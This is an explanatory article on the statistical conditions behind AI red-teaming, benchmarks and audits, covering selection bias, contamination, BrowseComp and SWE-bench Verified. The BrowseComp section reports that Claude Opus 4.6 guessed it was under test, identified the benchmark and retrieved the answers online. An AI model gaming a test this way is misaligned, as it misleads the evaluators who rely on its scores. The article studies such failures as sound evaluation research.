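# Independence assumptions in AI red-teaming and audits

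## What has to be independent of what

Independence assumptions in AI testing are the conditions under which an evaluator can infer a system's general behavior from its answers to a chosen set of questions. Evaluators cannot ask a chatbot every possible question, so they pick a few hundred or a few thousand, score the answers and publish a figure. Readers take that figure to describe the whole system, including its behavior in millions of conversations that nobody examined. That inference is sound only if the choice of questions, the system's answers, the separate runs of the test and the scoring are unrelated to one another in specific ways.

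Benchmark testing is the simplest kind of evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, given to every system, with a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluator reports the share of questions each system answers correctly or, for a safety benchmark, the share of harmful requests it complies with.

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for failures by trying to make a system produce something it shouldn't, such as working instructions for a weapon or a stranger's private data. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, distinguishes two uses of the term. Discovering unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of testers who are free to explore, while checking whether a particular safeguard holds requires specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*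 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists both uses and adds that red-teaming can enrich the company's existing safety metrics. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, the work also helps to build benchmarks that evaluators can reuse. A prompt that one tester tried on a hunch can therefore become a test item, which has to represent many inputs that nobody tried rather than just show that a failure can happen.

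A textbook chapter on red-teaming, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary teams that each spend fifty hours testing the same model. One has fifty testers who spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks, and the other has five experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. The first team tries more kinds of attack and the second devises harder ones, so they would probably count different numbers of failures. Each count depends on the testing as well as the model.

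An audit checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against a claim or a requirement. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 obliges providers of automated hiring tools to commission a measurement of how often the tool selects candidates from each demographic group, relative to the group with the highest selection rate. Bogen complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" almost interchangeably, and the techniques do overlap, since an auditor may run a benchmark or hire a red team. The name hardly matters for the statistics, because the conclusion always rests on a chosen set of inputs.

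### Notation and five conditions

A probe, x, is a question, prompt or task that an evaluator gives a system to learn about it. The system may answer the same probe differently each time, so its behaviour on x is a response distribution, p(y | x, c). This gives the probability of each possible answer y, given x and the context c, which includes any standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the available tools. A score, s, assigns each answer a number. Here s = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so a mean score is a failure rate. The target distribution, Q, covers the inputs about which the evaluator wants a conclusion, usually those the system receives in real use.

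For every input in the target, let R = 1 if an evaluator chose it as a probe and R = 0 if not. Survey statisticians use the same marker for the people whose answers they managed to record. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) credits this seemingly trivial device with a great advance, because it let statisticians write down selection bias and model it.

In these terms an evaluation can need up to five conditions.

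1. *No prior exposure.* The chosen probes and their answers have not shaped the system's training or anything that the system can look up. Formally, if θ stands for the system together with everything it can consult, and X for the set of probes, p(θ | X) = p(θ). Learner drivers who have practised the examiner's own route can pass without being able to drive anywhere else. A breach goes by the name of contamination.

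2. *Same behaviour when tested.* The system answers an input the same way whether or not it is a probe: p(y | x, c, R = 1) = p(y | x, c, R = 0). Motorists brake for a speed camera, so the average speed at the camera is not the average speed on the road. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, makes a breach possible.

3. *Accounted-for selection.* Evaluators choose, stop and drop probes and runs without regard to the outputs, or by a rule that the analysis allows for: P(R = 1 | x, y) = π(x), where the evaluator knows π and it is nowhere zero on the target. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million Americans, found 57% for the Republican Alf Landon, and saw Franklin Roosevelt win by 62% to 37%. As Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, recount, practically everyone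 in the sample was wealthy.

4. *No interference.* The outcome of one run does not affect another, and the analyst counts groups of related probes as groups. For separate runs, leaving out the context, p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(y₁ | x₁) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ). Thirty pupils who copy from one another hand in something closer to one exam than to thirty. Ten rewordings of a single question have a similar defect even if the runs never touch.

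5. *Separate errors.* The attacker, judge or auditor does not tend to fail on the same items as the system under examination. Let e = 1 on items where the system goes wrong and m = 1 on items where the checker does; then Cov(e, m) = 0. A proofreader who learned to spell from the writer's own faulty dictionary will pass exactly the words that most need correcting.

The *Literary Digest* case shows why accounted-for selection is harder to achieve than it looks. The magazine's poll was biased because it picked respondents by something correlated with their votes, even though it did not pick them by the votes themselves. Similarly, a benchmark author who never sees the system's answers can still favour short, clearly worded questions, and a system may do better on those than on the muddled requests of real users.

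None of the five conditions concerns who pays the evaluator, which is a matter of organisational independence. Bogen describes the usual grades of this independence: a first-party assessment by the company itself, a second-party one by a reviewer under contract to the company, and a third-party one by somebody with greater distance from the company. She prefers to ask who controls the choice of systems and questions, who decides what to publish, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work. In one of her cases, an audit of the hiring company pymetrics, academic researchers were paid through a grant to their university before they delivered results, and the contract barred the company from editing the findings.

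Organisational independence matters a good deal for trust, but it cannot replace the statistical conditions. If an auditor with no ties to a developer uses a public question set on which the developer trained its model, the result is worthless, however honest the auditor is. A developer's own staff can satisfy every condition on the list by drawing fresh questions at random from logs of real use. A lack of organisational independence becomes a statistical problem at one point, the choice of methods. Bogen warns that organisations that test themselves may choose in advance the methods most likely to give a favourable result. This is a conflict of interest and, in the notation above, also a correlation between R and s.

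### How large the selection error is

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the damage that such a correlation does. Take a list of all the inputs in the target, each entered as often as it occurs, and let every input have one fixed score. The mean score among the probes is E(Rs) / E(R), where E is the average over the whole list. Subtract the mean over all inputs, E(s), and put both terms over E(R). The numerator becomes E(Rs) − E(R)E(s), which is the covariance of R and s, and E(R) is just the share of inputs that served as probes. Hence:

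mean score among probes − mean score over all inputs = Cov(R, s) / P(R = 1)

This is algebra and needs no assumption about how anyone chose the probes. Meng then rewrites the right-hand side as a product, ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between R and s, f is the share of inputs probed and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. He calls the factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

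Suppose a system receives ten million inputs in a month and fails on 500,000 of them, or 5%. An evaluator probes 100,000 of the inputs and finds 1,000 failures, a failure rate of 1%. Let R be 1 for each input the evaluator probes and s be 1 for each input on which the system fails, with both 0 otherwise. The product Rs is 1 for 1,000 of the ten million inputs, so E(Rs) is 0.0001, while E(R)E(s) is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The covariance of R and s is therefore −0.0004. Dividing it by E(R), which is 0.01, gives −0.04, so the evaluator's estimate is four percentage points below the true failure rate.

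Here the evaluator has understated the failure rate by a factor of five because of a correlation of only about −0.018, which most researchers would treat as zero.

The correlation is small partly because it could not have been much larger. Two lopsided yes-or-no variables can correlate only so strongly, and Meng gives the bounds. With 1% of inputs probed and 5% failing, ρ cannot fall below about −0.023, the value it would take if the evaluator had missed every failure. In the example, ρ is four-fifths of that value. Anyone who judges the size of ρ by the standards of other fields will therefore misjudge it.

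*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review that restates Meng's result, notes that random sampling keeps ρ on the order of 1/√N, where N is the population size. For ten million inputs, that is about 0.0003. The correlation in the example is about 58 times as large, so the evaluator's error is about 58 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

Another measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn inputs that would have given an equally accurate estimate. By Meng's formula, it is approximately f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ². In the example this is about 30, so the evaluator's 100,000 probes estimate the overall failure rate about as accurately as 30 random ones would have. Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and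 reporting that support. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

More data of the same kind does not make the estimate accurate. With a correlation of 0.05, records on half of an entire population are worth at most 400 random ones. More data does shrink the reported margin of error, so, as Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the evaluator in the example treated the 100,000 probes as a random sample, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.94% to 1.06%, although the true value is 5%.

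Evaluators can't compute ρ from the probes alone, because R equals 1 for every probe and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Pollsters learn the value of ρ on election night, when the vote count gives them the true total. AI evaluators seldom get a true total. The nearest substitute is an outside measurement, such as a small random sample of real use that people score by hand.

Red-teamers make the opposite error on purpose, because their job is to find failures. If 30% of a red team's prompts succeed against a system that fails on 5% of ordinary inputs, Cov(R, s) / P(R = 1) is +0.25. The 30% figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

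### When the score itself depends on the choice

The identity rests on an assumption that is easy to pass over: each input has one score, and choosing the input as a probe does not alter it. Meng states the limit for surveys. His result holds where the analyst can trust the recorded values, so that a person who says "Clinton" does lean towards Clinton, and otherwise one faces what he calls a much harder problem. For AI systems this is the condition of the same behaviour when tested, and when it fails each input has two scores. Write s₁(x) for the score of x as a probe and s₀(x) for its score in ordinary use. The evaluator observes s₁ and wants to know the average of s₀. The gap between the two splits into a pair of terms:

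mean of s₁ among probes − mean of s₀ over all inputs = mean of (s₁ − s₀) among probes + Cov(R, s₀) / P(R = 1)

Choosing probes at random removes the last term, the selection error described earlier, apart from chance variation. It does not affect the other term, the change in behaviour. If a system fails on 5% of inputs in use but on 1% of the same inputs in tests, an evaluator who samples those inputs at random can expect to measure a failure rate of 1%, the same figure the evaluator in the earlier example saw.

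These errors produce similar results but need entirely different remedies, so it matters which one occurred. Suppose ordinary use is half single questions, on which the system never fails, and half long conversations, on which it fails one time in ten. The overall failure rate is 5%. A benchmark with nine single questions for every long conversation gives 1%. But an evaluator who knows both mixes can recover the 5% by counting each long conversation five times and each single question five-ninths of a time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another chapter of the same textbook, calls this mismatch between test and use covariate shift and describes it as the most correctable kind. When the test and the target differ greatly, the corrected estimate becomes erratic because a few heavily weighted probes dominate it. The correction fails altogether if the benchmark contains no long conversations,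 because there are none to reweight.

Now suppose the system fails on 5% of every kind of input in use but on 1% of every kind in a test. However the evaluator weights the probes, the average failure rate in the test is still 1%. The Stanford AIMS Lab researchers classify changes in p(y | x) as concept drift, and say that the evaluator must then collect new data from the target or model the change explicitly. Such a change can occur without any deception by the model. Their examples include an update to the model between test and release, and a different prompt template.

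### The same requirement in physics

Physicists have argued for decades over a requirement of this form in Bell tests. In these tests, a source sends out pairs of entangled particles, and a detector on each side measures its particle at one of several settings. The experimenters then compare the correlation between the results with a limit that John Bell derived in 1964. The limit applies to any theory that explains the results by hidden properties of the particles, usually written λ, and lets no influence travel faster than light. Measured correlations exceed the limit, but its derivation also assumes that the settings a and b are statistically independent of the hidden properties. *Requirements for a loophole-free photonic Bell test using imperfect setting generators* (2014) writes this condition as ρ(λ | a, b) = ρ(λ), where ρ is a distribution, not a correlation.

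Waegell and McQueen read this as the claim that random selection gives representative samples. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, writes it as ρ(λ | R) = ρ(λ), where R is the sampling procedure. This means that hidden properties must occur in the sample about as often as in the whole population. If λ is instead the answer that a system would give to an input, this requirement fails when R and s correlate.

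*Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020) describes an Innsbruck experiment from the late 1990s that completed its measurements on only about 5% of the photon pairs. The experimenters conceded that the pairs they registered might not represent the rest. Later experiments resolved this problem with far more efficient detectors.

Experimenters running Bell tests have chosen their measurement settings using random number generators, light from distant quasars and input from 100,000 people playing a video game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem*, independent random generators rule out a correlation between settings and hidden properties except under superdeterminism, the idea that the two are correlated whatever the experimenter does. *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2019) argues that neither quasars nor human players can rule this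 out, and *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) agrees that no test can. Even a weak correlation would be enough. Gallicchio (2013), in *Testing Bell's Inequality with Cosmic Photons*, calculates that prior events would need to fix only one in every 22 settings.

Random choice removes the ordinary ways a selection could come to depend on what it selects, but it does not prove that no dependence remains. Waegell considers a procedure good if it has shown no unexpected correlation with the properties an experimenter can see, and holds that an experimenter can do no better. Most physicists reasonably accept this, since the remaining possibility looks like a conspiracy of nature. AI evaluators have less reason to accept it, because developers can read a published question set and a model can detect the style of an exam, neither of which requires a conspiracy. Drawing questions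 at random from a published pool gives a representative sample of the pool, but every question in it remains just as exposed.

### Four kinds of claim

The claim an evaluator wants to make determines how many of the five conditions they need. Evaluation reports often fail to distinguish between four claims that need different conditions.

The weakest claim is that a failure exists: for at least one input x, the system can produce an answer with s = 1. A tester who shows that a chatbot gave out a working recipe for a nerve agent has made this claim. A stronger claim is about a rate, such as that the system grants 2% of the harmful requests it receives. The rate is the mean of s over the target distribution. A comparative claim is that one system is safer than another, so its mean failure score over the same target is lower. The strongest claim is that no serious failure exists, meaning that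 s = 0 for every input in some stated range, including inputs that nobody thought to try.

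## Test answers that a model can find: BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 hard research questions that OpenAI designed to test how well an AI agent can browse the web. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a search engine. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) explains that the answers are easy to verify, but finding the evidence for them can take a lot of searching. Agents therefore take the test with access to the open web, where papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose the questions and their answers. If a search can bring up the answers, the condition of no prior exposure is not met, even if the model's training data contained nothing from BrowseComp.

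### The eleven problems

In February 2026 Anthropic reported BrowseComp results for its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best score, 86.81% of questions answered correctly, came from a multi-agent version in which one copy of the model assigns the work and other copies search. On 6 March Anthropic lowered the score to 86.57%. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), an improved detection process had flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight of them.

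Nine of the 11 were ordinary leaks, in which a search turned up a page that gave the answer away. The other two were new to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. After a long search failed, the model inferred from the question's contrived wording that it was probably taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp, and recovered the answers from public material online. In one case it then confirmed the answer by an ordinary search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. Evaluation awareness here led to a breach of the assumption of no prior exposure, because the model used its suspicion to find the answers.

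The model tried the same thing on 16 other tasks and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, it never gave a usable answer because it had abandoned the real search to look for the benchmark. Anthropic does not consider any of this a safety failure, since nobody had restricted how the model could search.

The 11 problems are 0.87% of the benchmark. In the best single-agent run, where one copy of the model did all the work, the improved process flagged three more unintended solutions than the original process, or 0.24% of the benchmark. A multi-agent run may make more searches and so have more chances to find a leak, but counts of 11 and three are too small to show much.

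Anthropic corrected the two scores by different rules. In the multi-agent run, it reran 11 problems and the model failed three, so the number of correct answers fell from 1,099 to 1,096. In the single-agent run, Anthropic marked the three flagged solutions as wrong without rerunning them, so the count fell from 1,063 to 1,060. The published multi-agent lead is 2.84 percentage points, the same as before the corrections. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 multi-agent solutions as wrong, that score would be 85.94% and the lead 2.21 points. Neither rule is unreasonable, but comparing the scores requires applying the same rule to both.

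The correction is also one-sided, because it removes answers that the model gained by finding the benchmark but doesn't restore any that it lost by looking for it. Four lost answers would be worth 0.32 points, more than the whole correction. The model might well have failed those questions anyway, since it had already run out of better approaches.

### Pages that the agents' own searches create

Anthropic also found that agents were leaving traces on the web as they worked. A forum post, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, quotes the company's explanation that some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each phrase a visitor searches for, even if they sell nothing that matches. The sites apparently do this to attract people who type rare phrases into search engines. In Anthropic's example, a query about an eighth-grader's anonymous first blog post becomes a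 page on a retailer's site, with the whole query in its address.

Such a page may record how an earlier agent broke the question down and what it guessed, but it doesn't contain the answer. A later agent with the same question is likely to use similar words and find the page. The post compares this to the scent trails that ants leave to coordinate. A commenter on the post points out that it is unclear how much a later agent gains, and the post offers no measurement. Its author suspects that the traces at least make an agent more confident that it is taking a test.

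The traces violate two conditions. They expose the questions, and they break the condition of no interference because the outcome of one run can now affect another, even if the runs never communicate directly and take place in different months. The order of testing also starts to matter, because a model tested in September searches a web where agents tested in March have already left traces, so the two tests are not quite the same.

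Blocking individual addresses does not keep up with sites that automatically create new ones. The post suggests routing agents' searches through an isolated environment that cannot write to the public web. It also suggests checking a benchmark's questions against these sites before the first run, so that evaluators have a baseline for measuring later traces.

### How often search agents find the answers

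Models can also find the answers to other tests online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues named this problem after testing three search agents from Perplexity. They checked the agents' logs for copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. When answering about 3.4% of the 2,500 expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved a copy of the test that included the answers.

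To measure how much the leaks helped, Han and colleagues first compared accuracy on questions with and without a leak. This comparison can mislead because the leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest. So they blocked Hugging Face and ran the leaked questions again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. The two methods disagreed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agents did no better there with a leak than without one, yet blocking the site lowered the score of the company's Deep Research agent on the leaked questions.

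Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face and sorted them into three grades. In the mildest, the search results include links to the benchmark or to a likely source of it. In the next, the agent opens a page containing the question or its source passage. In the worst, the page also contains the answer. The researchers ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, it found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The agent scored 97.5% on questions where the search results had linked to the benchmark and it then found the answer, but not the question's wording on its own.

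Wang and colleagues' estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% is less secure. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on those whose search results showed no sign of the benchmark (20.8%). They assume that the two groups of questions are equally difficult. On another benchmark, MedQA, the same subtraction gives a negative number, since the agent scored 91.3% overall and 92.8% on the questions without such signs. This is more probably because the agent searched longer on hard questions, and so came across more pages of every kind, than because leaks made it worse. Four percentage points on 149 questions is also only about six answers, and the detector found an explicit answer for only three of the questions.

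### Exposure during training

Test questions can also appear in a model's training data, and search logs won't show this. Developers seldom publish that data, but *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test for exposure without it. The null hypothesis is that the model θ is independent of the test set X, which represents no prior exposure.

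The test relies on the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file. If the order is arbitrary, nothing would lead a model that has never seen the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other. But training on the file may teach a model which question follows which.

Language models produce text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one, and give every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. The evaluator joins all the questions together in the published order and computes this probability, then shuffles the questions and computes it again, m times in all. If k of the shuffled versions turn out more probable than the published one, the p-value is:

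p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

For an unexposed model, the published order is one more shuffle, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 versions. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, and ranking first gives a p-value of 0.01. An evaluator who calls a model exposed whenever p is 0.05 or less will misclassify at most 5% of unexposed models.

With m shuffles, the p-value can never fall below 1 / (m + 1), so strong evidence requires a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore added a second version of the test. It divides the file into blocks, 50 in their experiments, and measures how much more probable the published order is than the average shuffle within each block. A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. A small positive difference can be strong evidence if it recurs from block to block.

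To measure the method's sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text plus known numbers of copies of ten test sets. Both versions of the test detected all seven sets that occurred ten or more times and none of the three that occurred once. In further trials, the detection threshold was around four copies. They found little sign of exposure when they applied the second version to well-known public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The clearest result on a single benchmark was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, which they warned was borderline given how many combinations they had tried.

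The method needs token probabilities, so an evaluator who receives only finished answers cannot use it. It also needs the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely before publication. Real files often violate this. MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, consists of 57 files, and on 14 of them the test flagged one of two control models: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and a model trained only on biomedical texts. Repeated questions or numbering can produce such false alarms. Authors can easily prevent them by shuffling their questions once before publication and stating that they did so.

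Even under ideal conditions, the method detects only copies that preserve the published order. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) notes that paraphrasing can defeat checks based on a text's probability, and that shuffling the questions weakens the check based on their order. A developer could train a model on every question and answer without teaching it the published order, by reshuffling the file before each pass.

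Some later uses of the test take too little account of this. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) used it with two other detectors to select models that had supposedly not seen certain benchmarks. But Oren and colleagues also obtained high p-values for test sets that they had put into the training data once each, so the test is much better at supporting a claim that a model has seen a benchmark than a claim that it hasn't. *Excess Separability* (2026) keeps the counting rule but does not depend on question order. It requires access to the model's internal activations, which it uses to train a simple classifier to tell two sets of items apart. It then subtracts what irrelevant features could achieve and shuffles the items' labels.

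### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. The model is given a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It gave two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

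One is faulty scoring. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16.4% of the benchmark. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that required details such as a particular function name, 18.8% had tests for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining flawed problems had other defects. Because OpenAI selected problems that o3 had trouble solving, the 59.4% rate should not be assumed to hold for those it found easy.

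The other reason is that models had already been exposed to some of the problems. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. For some problems, all three reproduced the original human fix or verbatim details of the task. Gemini did so for one problem when the prompt contained little more than the problem's ID number. These examples show that exposure occurred, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

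Faulty tests lower a score by rejecting correct work, and exposure raises it. The two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible score is no evidence that either is absent. The faulty tests also helped reveal the exposure, because a model that passes a test requiring unclear details has probably seen those details before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter whose name the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

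OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less exposure and no complete copy of a fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so the less exposed benchmark still had the scoring problem.

### Checks, and why the score may hardly move

The most direct check for exposure is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether the score falls. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with 335 questions, each depending on a fact published in the preceding 90 days. Without tools, the best model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, but every model scored below 2% on the new set. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new set than on BrowseComp, although the two sets took people about the same effort.

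Contamination may not explain all of that fall. *LiveBrowseComp* points out that a model with broad knowledge can guess the answer to a question it has never seen and then confirm the guess on the web. The new questions also deliberately cover obscure events, so they differ from the old ones in more than date. A cleaner comparison would be to write one set of questions, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. Any difference in scores beyond chance would then come from publication. But with 633 questions in each half and scores near 87%, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the comparison could detect an effect of 25 points but not one of 0.25 points.

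New questions also become less useful as tests once people publish them. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) aims to stay current by automatically generating 400 English and 400 Chinese questions from the live web.

Evaluators can instead block the sources of leaks. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, had a second model read every transcript for signs of a leak, checked the flagged cases by hand and counted confirmed leaks as wrong answers. A better detection process later found three more cases. A stricter approach is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents, as *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does. *CORE* (2026) puts that collection at 100,195 documents for 830 questions. Every model searches the same documents and agents can't leave traces in them, but a model could still have learned answers in training.

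Blocking can also change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers removed from this collection every document that supported a correct answer. Six models averaged 26.1% without search, but only 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. Fruitless searching had apparently led them away from answers they could give without search. A blocklist that removes genuine evidence along with the leaks may therefore make a model look worse than it is.

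The simplest way to estimate how much leaks changed a score is to rerun only the affected questions with the leaks removed, as Anthropic did. The change in the score is the share of questions affected multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them. For the multi-agent run, that is 0.87% × (1 − 8/11), or 0.24 points. For Humanity's Last Exam, Han and colleagues' figures give 3.4% × 15 points, or about half a point. The change is small if leaks are rare or if the model could have answered most of the affected questions anyway, and on BrowseComp both were true. But the estimate covers only detected leaks that occurred during the search.

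A quarter of a point hardly matters to a claim about a rate, but it can matter more to a claim that one system is better than another, because the leaks may well be concentrated among the hardest questions. The model searched for the answers to BrowseComp only after its legitimate searches had failed. After the correction, 170 questions remained unsolved, and a better system has to gain most of its advantage on those. If the next system solves 30 of them, ten by finding the answers online, the leaks add only 0.8 points to its score but account for a third of its apparent improvement.

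## Providers that know the auditor's questions: advertising searches and fairness audits

The BrowseComp agents found test answers that other people had left online. In some audits, the company behind the system learns what the auditor asks and changes the system's answers itself. This breaks the condition that the system behaves the same when tested as in normal use, even if the model can't recognise a test.

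Meta's public Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Carrier Management (2025) republished a December 2025 Reuters report that describes the company's response, drawing on internal documents. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which reprints the full text, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Reuters reports that Meta cleaned up the results it believed regulators were seeing, but does not report that it singled out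 the regulators' own accounts.

According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. Japan never imposed the verification rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". However, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports preliminary EU findings against the company.

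Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that there is nothing misleading about removing scams from the library, because Meta removes them from its platforms too. He wrote that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform, and added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

The deletions were real, as Stone says, but they still undermine the regulators' inference. Suppose 10,000 fraudulent advertisements are running and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes every scam from the search results but only 5% of the scams on the platform. The fall in user reports is better evidence, because what users report doesn't depend on the regulators' keywords, but the figure comes from Meta. A regulator could check for such a clean-up by searching for new terms, drawn at random from a very long list, and comparing the results with those for the usual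 terms. If scams appear only under the new terms, the usual searches no longer represent the platform.

### How few answers a provider has to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the Ad Library case and studies a more formal version of the problem. A regulator audits a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The provider knows which queries come from the regulator and can override the model's answers to them without changing the model its customers use.

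The regulator wants to know whether the model treats two groups of people alike, and measures this with the demographic parity gap:

d = share of group 1 that receives a yes − share of group 0 that receives a yes

The provider passes if the size of the gap, |d|, is at most a tolerance ε. The gap does not depend on whether the decisions are correct, so the provider can make any changes to its answers that bring the two shares closer together.

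If the audit covers n₁ people from group 1 and n₀ from group 0, changing one answer moves the first group's share by 1/n₁ or the second group's by 1/n₀. The larger step is the one in the smaller group, whose size is n_min. No single change can therefore reduce the gap by more than 1/n_min, and a provider that has to remove the excess |d| − ε needs at least this many changes, m, rounded up to a whole number:

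m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

For example, an audit might use 400 queries, 200 from each group, with a tolerance of 0.05. If the model approves 100 people in one group and 88 in the other, the approval rates are 50% and 44%, so the gap is 0.06 and the provider should fail. The gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01, which is two people in a group of 200. The provider can therefore pass by changing two refusals in the second group to approvals, which raises that group's approval rate to 45% and alters 0.5% of the answers.

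A gap is even easier to hide when the groups differ in size. To hide an excess gap of 0.1, a provider must change 20 answers if each group has 200 people, but only four if the smaller group has 40.

A provider that changes as little as possible ends up almost exactly at the tolerance. A regulator who audits many providers could look for results that bunch just inside that tolerance, although one such result proves nothing.

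### Verification queries

An auditor can also plant questions to which it already knows the system's true answer, meaning the answer that ordinary users receive. Suppose the auditor includes k of these verification queries and the provider alters m of the n answers. Let q be the probability that the provider fails to recognise a verification query as such. Each one then comes back altered with probability qm/n. The chance that all k come back unaltered is (1 − qm/n)^k, so:

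probability of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

In the example, m/n is 2/400. With q at 0.8, a value Godinot and colleagues use for illustration, five verification queries catch the provider about 2% of the time and fifty about 18%. The formula treats the verification queries as independent draws, which is a good approximation only when there are few of them. By an exact count, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching two altered answers among 400 must know 311 of the true answers in advance, even if the provider recognises none of the verification queries, so there would be little left to audit.

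The formula assumes that a single mismatch with a known answer proves manipulation, which is reasonable only if the known answers came from the system itself. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these answers by asking crowd workers or querying the provider's public service. Crowd workers can only supply the correct decision, and an honest model gets some decisions wrong. One of the models in the paper's experiments is right in about two-thirds of cases, so about a third of its honest answers would look altered.

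### Hiding the audit set

Verification queries take a lot of resources, so Godinot and colleagues try to make the provider change more answers instead. Their protocol uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry.

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of inputs, say 2,000. Either side can propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
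2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the table. The auditor can't read the answers from the digest, but can use it later to detect any change to the table.
3. The auditor draws an audit set at random from the candidates, say 400 of them, and keeps the choice secret.
4. To read an answer, the auditor writes a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the entry it wants, encrypts every number and sends the list. The provider cannot tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted zeros.
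5. The provider multiplies the table by the encrypted list, which the encryption scheme allows it to do without decrypting anything. The zeros cancel all the other entries. If the answers are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the list is 0, 0, 1, 0, the result is 1×0 + 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, which is the third answer. The provider sees this result only in encrypted form.
6. The auditor decrypts the result and checks it against the digest. After reading all 400 answers this way, it computes the gap.

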